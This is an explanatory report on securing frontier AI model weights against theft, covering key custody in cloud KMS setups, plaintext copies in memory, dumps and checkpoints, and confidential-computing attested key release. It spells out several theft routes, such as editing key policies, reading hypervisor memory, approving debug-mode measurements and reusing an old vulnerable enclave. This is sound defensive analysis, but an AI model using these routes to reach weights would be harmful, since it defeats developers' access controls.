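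This seems to conflict with the assurance in AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* that data encrypted before upload is never exposed to anyone else, including AWS. If the wrapping key is in AWS's own KMS, that assurance depends on AWS following its normal procedures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are considering a provider that has turned against its customer or been taken over by an attacker, so both descriptions can be accurate. But a developer that wants to count everyone who could decrypt its weights can't exclude the provider's staff just because they aren't supposed to decrypt them.

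The developer can also run its own KMS on a machine it owns. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems right for an attacker who controls only the cloud account, but whoever administers the new machine can probably change its rules. The developer has replaced one group of administrators with another, which is an improvement if the second group is smaller or harder for an attacker to reach.

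Running a KMS is also difficult. The developer has to protect the keys and secure a connection that may cross the internet. It also has to check attestations correctly, since a mistake could let an attacker's software pass as approved. A company with little experience of this might run a key service that is easier to break into than Amazon's.

The third place is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) where the model runs. The TEE generates the wrapping key, and the key never leaves it. No employee needs a decrypt right, and neither the cloud provider nor the developer's administrators can gain one by editing a policy outside the TEE. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement. The software in the TEE can use the key, so the people who choose that software still affect how the key is used.

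A TEE may have no permanent storage, which makes it hard to keep a key there. One solution is to keep the TEE running with the key in its encrypted memory, but the key is lost if the machine loses power. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to accept that risk, so it will probably keep another copy of the weights encrypted under a different key. Whoever controls the second key can also decrypt the weights, however well the TEE protects the first.

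### Keys held outside the cloud

A developer can keep using the cloud's KMS but hold the wrapping key somewhere else, in what AWS calls an external key store. The KMS passes each request through a connecting program to a key manager outside AWS, which does its part of the encryption or decryption and returns the result. Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys* also lists external storage among the options for a customer's keys. The developer becomes responsible for keeping the key available and not losing it.

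The main advantage is that the developer can stop the cloud provider from unwrapping any more data keys by disconnecting the key manager or deleting the external key. A server that already has a data key can keep using it, as with the virtual disk.

An external key manager gives less protection against the developer's own administrators. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example edits the key policy on AWS and then asks the KMS to decrypt. If the external manager answers every request that AWS forwards, he gets the data key as before. To stop him, the external manager would need its own rules about who can decrypt, and different people would have to control those rules.

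Such rules may not be enough on Google's storage, where the same service agent makes the request for every reader. An attacker with a storage read right would look like any other user to the key manager. An external key is therefore a good defence against the cloud provider, but it may do little to reduce how many of the developer's own employees can get at the weights. It can even add to the people who can get at them, if another company runs the key manager and its staff can change the rules.

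### Keeping the KMS offline

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. This is practical because a server decrypts the weights only when it loads the model, then keeps them in memory while it runs.

If the developer loads a model during one 20-minute period each day and keeps the KMS offline otherwise, the KMS is available about 1.4% of the time. An attacker who has stolen an account with a decrypt right has to wait for that period, when the developer's staff are more likely to be watching. This method suits a model that runs on a few servers for a small number of people. A popular chat service has to start new servers at all hours, so its KMS would rarely be offline.

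The people who can connect the KMS now matter as well. In a cloud KMS, the simplest way to take a key offline is to disable it, but AWS's standard policy lets key administrators enable it again. An attacker who took over an administrator's account would need only one more step, re-enabling the key. If the KMS ran on the developer's own machine and someone had to plug in a cable to connect it, the attacker would also need help from a person in the building.

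## Who can reach the weights once they are decrypted for use?

Taking the key-management service (KMS) offline prevents new decryptions, but servers that have already loaded the model keep the weights as plaintext in memory, perhaps for weeks. Someone who can read that memory doesn't need a storage read right or a decrypt right to get the weights. The KMS log would show only the server's legitimate request for the data key.

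### Why servers can't just run the encrypted model

A computer can do a model's multiplications and additions on AES-encrypted weights, but the results are meaningless. Training needs plaintext weights too, because at each step the software runs the model, measures its error and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A computer can calculate the encrypted form of *a* + *b* or *a* × *b* from the encrypted forms of *a* and *b*, without the key. This used to be too slow to be practical for language models. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues cited several minutes for a single pass through a model with about 100 million weights. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 21.6 seconds on eight graphics chips (GPUs).

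On November 30 the start-up Belfort released Bel-0, which runs a similar Llama model on encrypted prompts at two tokens per second (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). It uses eight Nvidia B200 chips and is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*). A model with a trillion weights is 125 times larger, so if computing time grew in proportion, the same chips would need about a minute for each token.

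These systems also don't protect a developer against weight theft, because they hide the user's prompt from the company running the model, and that company still has the weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that the server holds the weights in plaintext and that the system does not try to protect them. Bel-0 had no secret weights to protect, since anyone can download Llama.

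Encrypting the weights is a separate option, as *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains. If the prompt is encrypted as well, the computer has to multiply two encrypted numbers, which takes substantially more computation than other homomorphic operations, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). A hobby-scale project, *fhe-llm-demo*, keeps the weights encrypted on the server throughout, but its model has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and answers 20 memorised questions.

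Another method, secure multi-party computation, splits the calculation among several parties who keep their data hidden from one another. The first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for hosted models.

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster in a year, so it may not stay impractical for long. But it would still matter who holds the key. In the usual schemes, the model's answers are encrypted under the same key as the weights, so whoever can decrypt the answers can also decrypt the weights.

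### Where the plaintext is during a normal load

A server that runs a large model has an ordinary processor and several accelerators, usually GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic. The processor's memory is called host memory, and the accelerators have separate memory. The weights pass through both kinds of memory. The table shows the path of a file that the developer encrypted before uploading it.

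| Step | What is readable, and where | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the file | Nothing yet; the server has ciphertext and the encrypted data key | Nobody without the key |
| Unwrap the data key | The data key, in host memory | The server's administrators, whoever controls the hypervisor, and anyone who can attach a debugger to the loading program |
| Decrypt the file | The weights, in host memory | The same people |
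| Copy to the accelerators | The weights, in both memories and on the connection between them | The same people, and someone who has attached a recording device to the connection |
| Serve users | The weights, in accelerator memory | The server's administrators, whoever controls the hypervisor, anyone with debugging access to the accelerators, and possibly someone on a neighbouring machine that can reach the accelerators |

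If Amazon S3 decrypts the file instead, the weights are readable on the server from the first step.

Memory may hold several copies of the weights during decryption. When Zhu and colleagues loaded a tensor of about 300 megabytes, memory use peaked at nearly 900 megabytes because their software briefly held the encrypted tensor and two decrypted copies. Freeing this memory doesn't necessarily overwrite it, so fragments of the weights may remain until other data replaces them.

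If the software erases the data key after loading the weights, the key is in memory for only a few minutes, a shorter time than the weights. Someone who reads host memory during that time can take the 32-byte key and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted file. After the key is erased, they would have to copy out the weights themselves, which are much larger, so the developer's limits on outgoing data become useful again.

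A very large model doesn't fit on one machine. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so two terabytes of weights need at least four such servers. A thief who reads one server's memory gets only part of the model. Splitting the weights this way gives little protection against an administrator, who can usually sign in to all four servers.

### Administrators, hypervisors and debuggers

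An administrator of the server can normally read the memory of any program on it. He can also replace the serving software with a version that saves the weights to a file.

Cloud servers are often virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the computer between them, and whoever controls it can read a virtual machine's memory without an account on that machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud companies also have administration tools that can duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services. A duplicate that includes the machine's memory would also include the decrypted weights.

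Some providers have tried to prevent their own staff from accessing customers' data. AWS designed its Nitro System to do this and promises it in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify, though AWS had another company examine Nitro's. A developer using Nitro has better grounds for leaving AWS's staff out of its count of people who can reach the weights than one relying on a general assurance, but the restrictions don't affect the developer's own administrators.

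Debugging tools can expose the weights to people who don't intend to steal them. vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used program for running language models, describes how to investigate crashes on Nvidia's GPUs. An engineer can make the GPU stop at an error and wait for a debugger, with all its memory intact, or have the system write a core dump, a file recording the GPU's state when the program failed.

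By default the core dump contains everything in GPU memory, which for a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes. The vLLM project recommends settings that leave the memory out, mainly because such large files are impractical. It also advises against enabling core dumps in production because they slow the GPU. But a developer can't assume that every engineer fixing an urgent bug will follow this advice.

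Other people can reach loaded weights as part of their job, such as researchers who run their own code on machines where a model is in memory.

### Copies that nobody needs a key to read

A core dump remains after a program crashes, but it may be lost if the program ran in a temporary environment, so the vLLM project explains how to send it to permanent storage. Anyone who can read that storage can search the dump for weights, and no key policy applies to the dump unless the developer encrypts it too.

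Local caches cause a similar problem. Decrypting a large model whenever a server restarts takes time, so an engineer may save the decrypted file on the server's own disk. The next restart is quicker and makes no request to the KMS. A virtual machine may also write parts of the weights to disk when its memory is full.

Training produces many more copies. The software regularly saves the weights in files called checkpoints, so a crash doesn't destroy months of work. A 90-day run that saves every three hours writes 720 checkpoints. The early ones are poor models, but the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. *CloakLM* treats training as less exposed than serving because the weights keep changing and stay on tightly managed machines. That is reasonable for weights in memory, but a saved checkpoint doesn't change and may remain on disk for years.

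Researchers may also keep copies of the model for their experiments, including compressed copies. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and the compressed model often works almost as well.

The weights also exist in plaintext before they are first encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to destroy this plaintext and, until then, to strengthen security on the training servers as far as possible. Alternatively, the developer can train and finish the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypt the weights before they leave it. This could suit models that need RAND's two highest security levels, for which the developer may want to prevent even its own staff from reading the weights directly.

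Destroying the plaintext is much easier once nobody is working on the model. A developer often continues training a released model to make the next version, and its researchers keep studying it. Without the plaintext, they would have to get the weights through the KMS each time, which is slower but leaves a record. To destroy the plaintext, the developer also has to find every old checkpoint and cached copy. If it encrypted checkpoints from the start, it could destroy their keys instead of finding the files.

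Training in a TEE avoids that search for the final weights, but it is a bigger undertaking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of such a system in their paper, and they warn that insecure backups can expose the weights of a model that is otherwise served securely.

### Is key custody the boundary of access?

When the weights are stored in an encrypted file, who holds the key is a good test of who can use them, since a backup engineer can't run the model from the ciphertext alone.

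The test works less well for a third employee, who administers the machines that serve the model. She has no permission to read the weight storage, and the key policy doesn't name her or let her edit it. Counting only the people named in the key policy would miss her, even though she can already copy the decrypted weights from the machines' memory.

A defender of the key-custody test could reply that anyone who controls the software of an account with decryption rights already counts as having custody of the key. This is a sensible definition of custody, and it would cover many administrators.

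A review of who can request decryption still misses people who can only read memory. A cloud technician with access to the hypervisor's memory tools may be unable to send a request from the server's account. A researcher's code may run on the accelerators without permission to contact the key management service. An engineer who opens an old core dump doesn't control any account with a decrypt right.

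The definition also fails if the developer revokes the server's permission to decrypt once the weights are loaded. The administrator would then have no control over the key, even indirectly, but she could still read the weights in memory. Her access ends only when the server clears that memory or she loses her privileges on the machine.

A count of people with access has to include anyone who can read a plaintext copy of the weights or the memory of a machine that has loaded them. For a model in constant use, these people may well outnumber those with rights to the key.

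### CryptoTensors: no plaintext file on disk

CryptoTensors, a file format by Zhu and colleagues, can reduce the number of plaintext copies. It replaces Safetensors, a common format for weight files, and works with existing programs such as vLLM. The file stays encrypted on disk, and the software decrypts each tensor in memory when a program first uses it.

The format also lets a developer write conditions into the file. When someone loads the model, the software first checks the file's digital signature, which would reveal any change to the conditions. It then checks one set of conditions locally, such as requirements for the machine it is running on. If these are met, it sends the file's header and measurements of the machine to a key service, which checks a second set before returning the master key.

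This encryption protects the weights from an attacker who has the whole file but not the keys. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy, and they don't study the security of that service or of key distribution. They also don't claim to protect the weights from whoever controls the machine after the key arrives. That person could read the master key and decrypt the whole file, or wait for the model to load and copy the decrypted tensors, which the software keeps in memory to avoid decrypting them again.

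Zhu and colleagues measured how much encryption slowed six models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. In vLLM, the largest took 112 seconds to load from an encrypted file, compared with just under 8 seconds from an ordinary one. They report that loading took about eight times as long on average, but their individual measurements range from six to twenty times. Once loaded, the model produced tokens almost as fast as it did without encryption.

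Most of the delay in loading encrypted files came from moving data in memory. Decryption took only about 14% of the loading time for one 300-megabyte tensor, so better software could make encrypted files load much faster. Engineers would then have less reason to keep a decrypted copy on disk.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM is designed to protect weights once they are in accelerator memory. It assumes that the server running the model can be trusted, including its operating system, hypervisor and drivers. The attackers it considers are outside that server. They may be on another machine in the data centre, using another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network, or have physically attached a device to the server.

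Such an attacker might obtain the raw contents of GPU memory without knowing which part of the model each section belongs to. Normally this is easy to work out, because software such as vLLM puts the weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order. CloakLM makes it harder in three ways:

1. It loads the model's layers in random order, so that someone recording the transfer can't infer the model's structure from the sequence.
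2. It scatters the weights across memory in pieces of 2 megabytes and can move them again later. The GPU keeps an address table, so the model still runs correctly.
3. It fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs, using models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They copied GPU memory with a published attack and tried to put the pieces back in order. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. They could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

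An attacker could not reassemble the pieces by trying every order. At 2 megabytes each, 64 megabytes make 32 pieces, which can be arranged in 32! ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. But each piece contains about a million readable weights, and the attacker might find patterns that show which pieces belong together. If the developer had published an earlier version of the model, the attacker could also compare the pieces with that. The test shows that one method of reassembly fails, which is weaker evidence than the figure of 10³⁵ suggests.

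The researchers also tested an attack that records data on its way to the GPU. They simulated the recording device in software and used a small model that sorts inputs into two groups. The attack recovered the model perfectly without CloakLM, but when the order of the layers was shuffled, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

With the added traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took just over eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds. At that rate, two terabytes would take about five and a half hours over one connection. This gives a developer more time to notice a theft, but an attacker could still finish overnight.

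CloakLM adds little delay to running a model. The traffic added about 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 36 seconds to loading the largest, and scattering the weights took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The researchers found no measurable delay in the model's replies unless they moved the pieces around very often.

CloakLM describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and says that someone who controls the server's operating system or can read the address table will defeat the system. It could therefore justify some confidence that a neighbouring customer can't use the weights, but it doesn't remove any of the server's own administrators from the count of people with access.

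## How does confidential computing tie the key to approved software instead of a person?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep the weights from the server's administrator, which CloakLM can't do. The hardware encrypts a TEE's memory with keys that the operating system and the hypervisor never have, as Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But a TEE hides whatever program runs inside it, including one that copies the weights for a thief. So the developer has to approve the software and make sure the data key reaches only a TEE running it.

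### How a TEE obtains the data key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a design for this exchange, known as attested key release. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a nonce, which here means a random number for a single request. Together they give these steps:

1. The TEE starts, and the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The software in the TEE generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays inside the TEE.
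3. The key-management service (KMS) sends a fresh nonce.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement, the nonce and the temporary public key.
5. The TEE sends the attestation to the KMS, along with the encrypted data key from storage.
6. The KMS checks the signature, compares the measurement with the approved value, and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent.
7. If everything matches, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
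8. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The administrator controls the ordinary server software that all these messages pass through. She can copy the reply from the KMS, but she doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt it. If she replaces the public key with her own, the hardware's signature no longer matches, and any attestation she recorded earlier contains the wrong nonce.

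When a request to AWS's KMS includes an attestation, AWS encrypts the reply with the public key in that attestation, so the data key is never readable on its way from the KMS to the TEE.

On Microsoft's Azure, one service checks the hardware's evidence and issues a signed token, and another, Key Vault, compares the token with the developer's conditions. Microsoft says each token is valid for eight hours, so it could describe the machine as it was hours earlier. Someone who steals a token still can't read the key, because Key Vault encrypts its reply with a public key from the token. Unlike AWS, Azure sends the TEE the actual key held in its hardware security module (HSM), and the customer has to mark that key as exportable.

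### What a key-release rule looks like

A strict key-release rule might be:

```
IF   the hardware maker's signature on the attestation is valid
AND  the nonce is the one just sent
AND  debug mode is off
AND  the software measurement is 3f9a...c2
THEN encrypt the data key to the public key in the attestation
ELSE refuse
```

Suppose an engineer adds a line to the serving program that saves the decrypted weights to a file. The new version has a different measurement, say b07e...51. The signature is still valid, the nonce is fresh and debug mode is off, but the KMS does not send the key because the measurement doesn't match the approved one.

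AWS's measurements are 384 bits long, and any change to the software alters about half of those bits. The KMS therefore can't use them to distinguish a small change from a large one, or a security fix from a change meant to steal the weights. Someone has to approve each new version before it can load the model.

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives an example rule for Nitro Enclaves, the company's TEE product, that lets one role decrypt only if the attestation contains a particular image hash. An engineer who can take on that role but has no valid attestation cannot decrypt, whereas under an ordinary key policy the role would be enough.

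This protection fails if another part of the policy allows decryption without an attestation. AWS's standard policy can allow this through IAM permissions. AWS suggests removing decryption from the account's permissions on the key, but an administrator who can still edit the policy can restore it.

A rule can also check the machine without checking the program. The sample rule in Microsoft's Azure walkthrough requires that the machine have a genuine AMD processor running a TEE and meet Azure's requirements for confidential virtual machines. The token also contains a measurement of what the machine loaded at launch, but the rule doesn't check it. In the walkthrough, an engineer signs in to the virtual machine and requests the key with a script. This is fine for a demonstration, but a developer that copied the rule for its weights would tie the key to a type of machine and would still have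 to count everyone who could sign in to that machine.

### Extending the TEE to the accelerator

A TEE on the processor doesn't protect the weights once they move to the accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use an accelerator with built-in confidential computing.

An accelerator can decrypt the weights itself. It produces its own attestation, the KMS releases the data key to it, and the processor only forwards ciphertext. The software on the processor needs no TEE because it never has the key or the decrypted weights.

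Alternatively, a TEE on the processor can obtain the data key, decrypt the weights, re-encrypt them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and send them across. The weights are then plaintext inside both chips' protected areas, so the developer has to approve the software in both. Having the accelerator decrypt the weights directly is simpler to reason about, but the leading chips don't work that way.

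*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 chip, found that NVIDIA's GPUs need a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU. Intel likewise describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE. The GPU proves its identity with a key the manufacturer burned into the chip, and it signs a report containing 64 records that describe its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these records with values NVIDIA publishes.

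The processor's TEE and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. Data for the GPU goes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can access. The TEE encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading that part.

NVIDIA has published few details of this design, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers from outside the TEE. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned data, and there is no public documentation of what each one does. Some control messages also revealed the type of operation under way, though their contents were encrypted. The researchers could not confirm how the GPU protects the main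 path for user data, including model weights, because the software that handles this path is closed-source.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, later found direct evidence of encryption on that path. When they copied data from a newer Blackwell GPU to the processor, they recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption software, enough to cover all the data. Weights travel from the processor to the GPU, and transfers in that direction ran at almost the same speed, so the weights are probably encrypted on the way in too. However, the researchers were measuring performance and did not test the system against an attacker.

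The level of protection also depends on the chip generation. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while Blackwell chips encrypt both. A developer that spreads a model over several H100s therefore has more places to guard than one using Blackwell.

TEEs no longer need to slow inference much. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, though standard serving software lost 30% to 40% until they changed its settings. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, a one-terabyte model split across eight GPUs would take about 12 seconds to copy.

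Confidential mode also blocks some of the ways to reach the weights through debugging tools. For instance, NVIDIA's profiling software turns off its tracing of GPU activity so that it can't leak protected memory, which means engineers lose a useful tool.

### NVIDIA's design for running a model on a customer's machines

Some customers want to run a proprietary model in their own data centre, where the developer controls neither the machines nor the staff. NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, provides a reference architecture for this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using the company's technology to protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs.

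The developer supplies encrypted weights and a complete software image for a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system. The customer's operator starts the machine. A verifier checks evidence from the processor, the GPU and the image. If the result satisfies the developer's policy, a key service releases the model key.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party certain powers and tries to keep others from it:

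| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software image and the release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | What data goes in, who may use the service and what it logs | Plaintext weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | The physical machines, the network and whether the service runs | Plaintext weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
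| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, the release policy and the configuration of the KMS | Administration of the machines, by default |

The operator can switch the server off but shouldn't be able to read the weights with the usual administrative tools. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with remote login disabled and no root shell (a command line with full control of the system). These settings close the gap in Microsoft's sample rule, where the TEE kept out the host but not someone who signed in to the virtual machine itself.

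The architecture comes with tests that a deployment should pass before it handles a real key. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the tester changes the image, the disk or the number of virtual processors, and the key service must withhold the key each time. The service must also withhold it if the GPU isn't in confidential mode or the certificates behind the attestation have expired. In another test, the tester tries to log in, attach a debugger or dump the machine's memory from the host. These tests are useful because a rule that accepts the right software may also accept the wrong software, and nobody would notice from normal use.

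NVIDIA's threat model doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels (clues such as timing that reveal secrets). It also doesn't cover a malicious image from the model provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

These exclusions weaken NVIDIA's claim, elsewhere in the architecture, that the model provider keeps "exclusive control" of its weights. The claim is reasonable with respect to the customer's ordinary administrators. But the key-release authority can approve a different program, and NVIDIA's flow puts the keys in an on-premises KMS. If the customer's staff administer that KMS, some of them have a way to get the weights.

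The exclusion of malicious images mainly concerns the customer, whose data the developer's software could leak. It also matters for the weights, because one dishonest engineer at the developer could add code to the image that leaks them. NVIDIA's design is meant to protect companies that don't trust one another. It does little to limit what the developer's own employees can do, and the developer presumably still has the weights on its own servers.

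### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard for the same problem. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may receive their key. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it, so an outsider can see which software they approved. This is harder to see when the rule is only a setting in a cloud account.

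The public demonstration releases a key when the measurement is approved and withholds it when the measurement has changed. It uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. It therefore shows that the rule works as written, but not whether real hardware would keep the weights secret. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

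The standard also makes permission expire. A TEE that has received the key must renew its authorisation regularly, or stop serving the model and wipe the key. This would help with a limitation of ordinary key services, which can't take back a data key once they have sent it. But the wiping is done by the program in the TEE, so a program with a flaw or a hidden copy of the key could ignore the deadline.

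### Who decides what software to approve?

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A system is trusted if something else relies on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. An attestation can show that a TEE is running the program the developer chose to trust, but the developer has to find out some other way whether the program is trustworthy.

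Azure offers an unusually strong defence against people who edit the key-release policy to let in their own software. The developer can mark the policy as immutable, after which it can't be changed, according to Microsoft's programming reference, *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. But this also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake in it. If an approved program turns out to have a serious flaw, the developer would have to disable the key and encrypt the weights under another one.

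The approved measurements may also be stored outside the rule. In NVIDIA's architecture, the verifier compares the evidence with a separate store of reference values. Anyone who can write to that store can approve a program without changing the rule, so a reviewer who reads only the rule would miss that person.

The people who write the approved software have a less obvious kind of power. The program has to decrypt the weights to do its job, and nothing in the hardware stops it from sending them somewhere else. Siddique gives the example of an application with an export function, which still has that function after attestation. Whoever writes such a function needs no decrypt right, and might add it for an innocent reason such as making backups.

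Mistakes can be as damaging as deliberate leaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the program reads its input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. The image also contains software by outsiders, such as the Linux kernel and machine-learning libraries. It would be silly to count every Linux contributor as having access to the weights, but excluding them is easier to justify if the developer keeps the image small and reviews each update. The approved program may not need to change often, since it can load many models.

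Source code has to be built into a program, and whoever controls the build machine can insert code that appears nowhere in the source. An attacker who tampers with the build tools can do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that tools for building Intel enclaves, an earlier kind of TEE, were downloaded over an unprotected connection, so anyone with enough control of the network could have replaced them.

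Some rules approve a signer instead of a measurement. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes one that checks who signed the enclave. With such a rule, the developer can release a new version without editing the rule, but anyone who can use the signing key can approve software. Unless the rule also checks the product and version, it accepts everything signed with that key, including test programs not meant for real weights.

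The hardware maker has a similar power over every TEE it sells. Whoever controls its signing keys could vouch for a TEE that doesn't exist, and the KMS would then send the data key to an ordinary computer. A developer can't remove this risk by managing its own staff well.

### Debug mode

Many TEEs have a debug mode that lets the host inspect them, which programmers need while developing software for them. If the KMS will release the key to a TEE in debug mode, anyone who can start one can probably read the weights.

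An AWS Nitro enclave in debug mode reports zeros in place of its software measurements, according to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*. A rule that requires a particular image hash will therefore refuse the enclave.

The safeguard works only if the rule contains such a hash. The values for the enclave's role and the server it runs on don't change to zeros in debug mode, so a rule that checked only those would accept a debug enclave. An engineer might also add the all-zero value to the approved list to get a test working. Every program in debug mode reports those zeros, so this would approve all of them.

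### Old versions that can still get the key

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in version 4 of its serving program and installs version 5 on every server. If it forgets to remove version 4's measurement from the rule, an attacker can still use the old program:

1. He finds a copy of version 4. The image normally contains no secrets, so the developer may not have guarded it closely.
2. He starts it in a genuine TEE, using an account that may contact the KMS.
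3. The hardware truthfully attests that version 4 is running, and the KMS sends the data key.
4. He uses the flaw to take control of the program and reads the key or the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It gives the attacker access through an account that looked harmless because only approved software could use it. He doesn't have to edit a policy, forge a signature or write any approved software.

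To prevent the attack, someone has to withdraw approval from old versions promptly. But operators like being able to go back to the previous version if an update fails, and NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells them to preserve the measurements needed for a rollback. That is sensible if they keep the measurements in a record and approve them again only when needed. If the old measurements stay on the approved list, each update adds another program that can obtain the key.

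The same applies to the processor's firmware, which can also have flaws. Azure's tokens include firmware version numbers, but according to Microsoft's guide, a release rule can only test whether two values are equal. A developer therefore can't write "version 8 or later" and has to list each acceptable version, then remember to delete any that are no longer acceptable.

If someone may already have used the flaw to extract the data key, the developer also has to re-encrypt the weights.

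### Reproducible builds and shared source code

The KMS receives only a measurement, and an approver can't tell from its 96 characters what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend two checks that connect the measurement to readable source code.

The developer can publish the source code or share it with the other parties, who can then check it for functions that save or send the weights. This makes a deliberate leak harder to hide, because whoever wrote it would have to get it past reviewers at another company with different interests.

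A reproducible build protects against a compromised build machine. Normally, building the same source code twice can give slightly different files, because the tools add details such as the time. A reproducible process removes these differences, so anyone who builds the same source gets an identical program and therefore the same measurement. If the developer and the cloud provider each build the program separately and get the same result, an attacker who controls only one of the build machines can't have added anything to it.

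Every step, from compiling the program to packaging the finished image, has to be reproducible. Otherwise an attacker could make the change at a step that nobody repeats. Even then, if both companies used the same tampered compiler, their builds would match and both would contain the leak. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, but this is slower and depends on their skill.

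NVIDIA's architecture requires less source code review. The companies can agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network connections without fully reviewing each other's code. Source review and reproducible builds are left to deployments that need high assurance. A commercial developer will prefer this approach, but if it wants to claim that its own engineers can't get the weights out, it needs at least an internal version of the stricter checks, because signatures and measurements only identify the program its engineers made.

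Neither check has any effect unless the person who approves measurements waits for the results. An employee who can add measurements alone can add one for an unofficial program, even if the official program was carefully reviewed.

### When even the developer never holds plaintext

If a developer trains a model inside a TEE, even its own staff need never have the plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise this option for the most dangerous models. An approved training program could start in a TEE and generate the model's random initial weights and the encryption keys there. It would encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to storage, so the developer's storage would contain only ciphertext. When training ended, the program would release the keys only to other TEEs running approved software, such as the program that serves users.

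Confidential computing reduces performance more when training a model than when serving a finished one. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 13% when they trained models of about 40 billion weights on eight GPUs, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and the loss at that scale could be quite different. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle.

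The larger drawback may be for research. Someone who wants to study the model's internal workings, test it for dangerous abilities or train it further would have to submit a program for approval. If researchers could approve their own programs, they would effectively have access to the weights. A strict developer would have someone else review the programs and would limit how much data each one could send out. With a limit of one megabyte per run, a program would need a million runs to leak a terabyte of weights.

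A developer also can't freeze the list of approved software forever. Processors need firmware updates, which can change the measurements, and the machines eventually wear out. Somebody has to keep the power to approve new measurements, or the model will become unreadable when the last machine that can open it fails.

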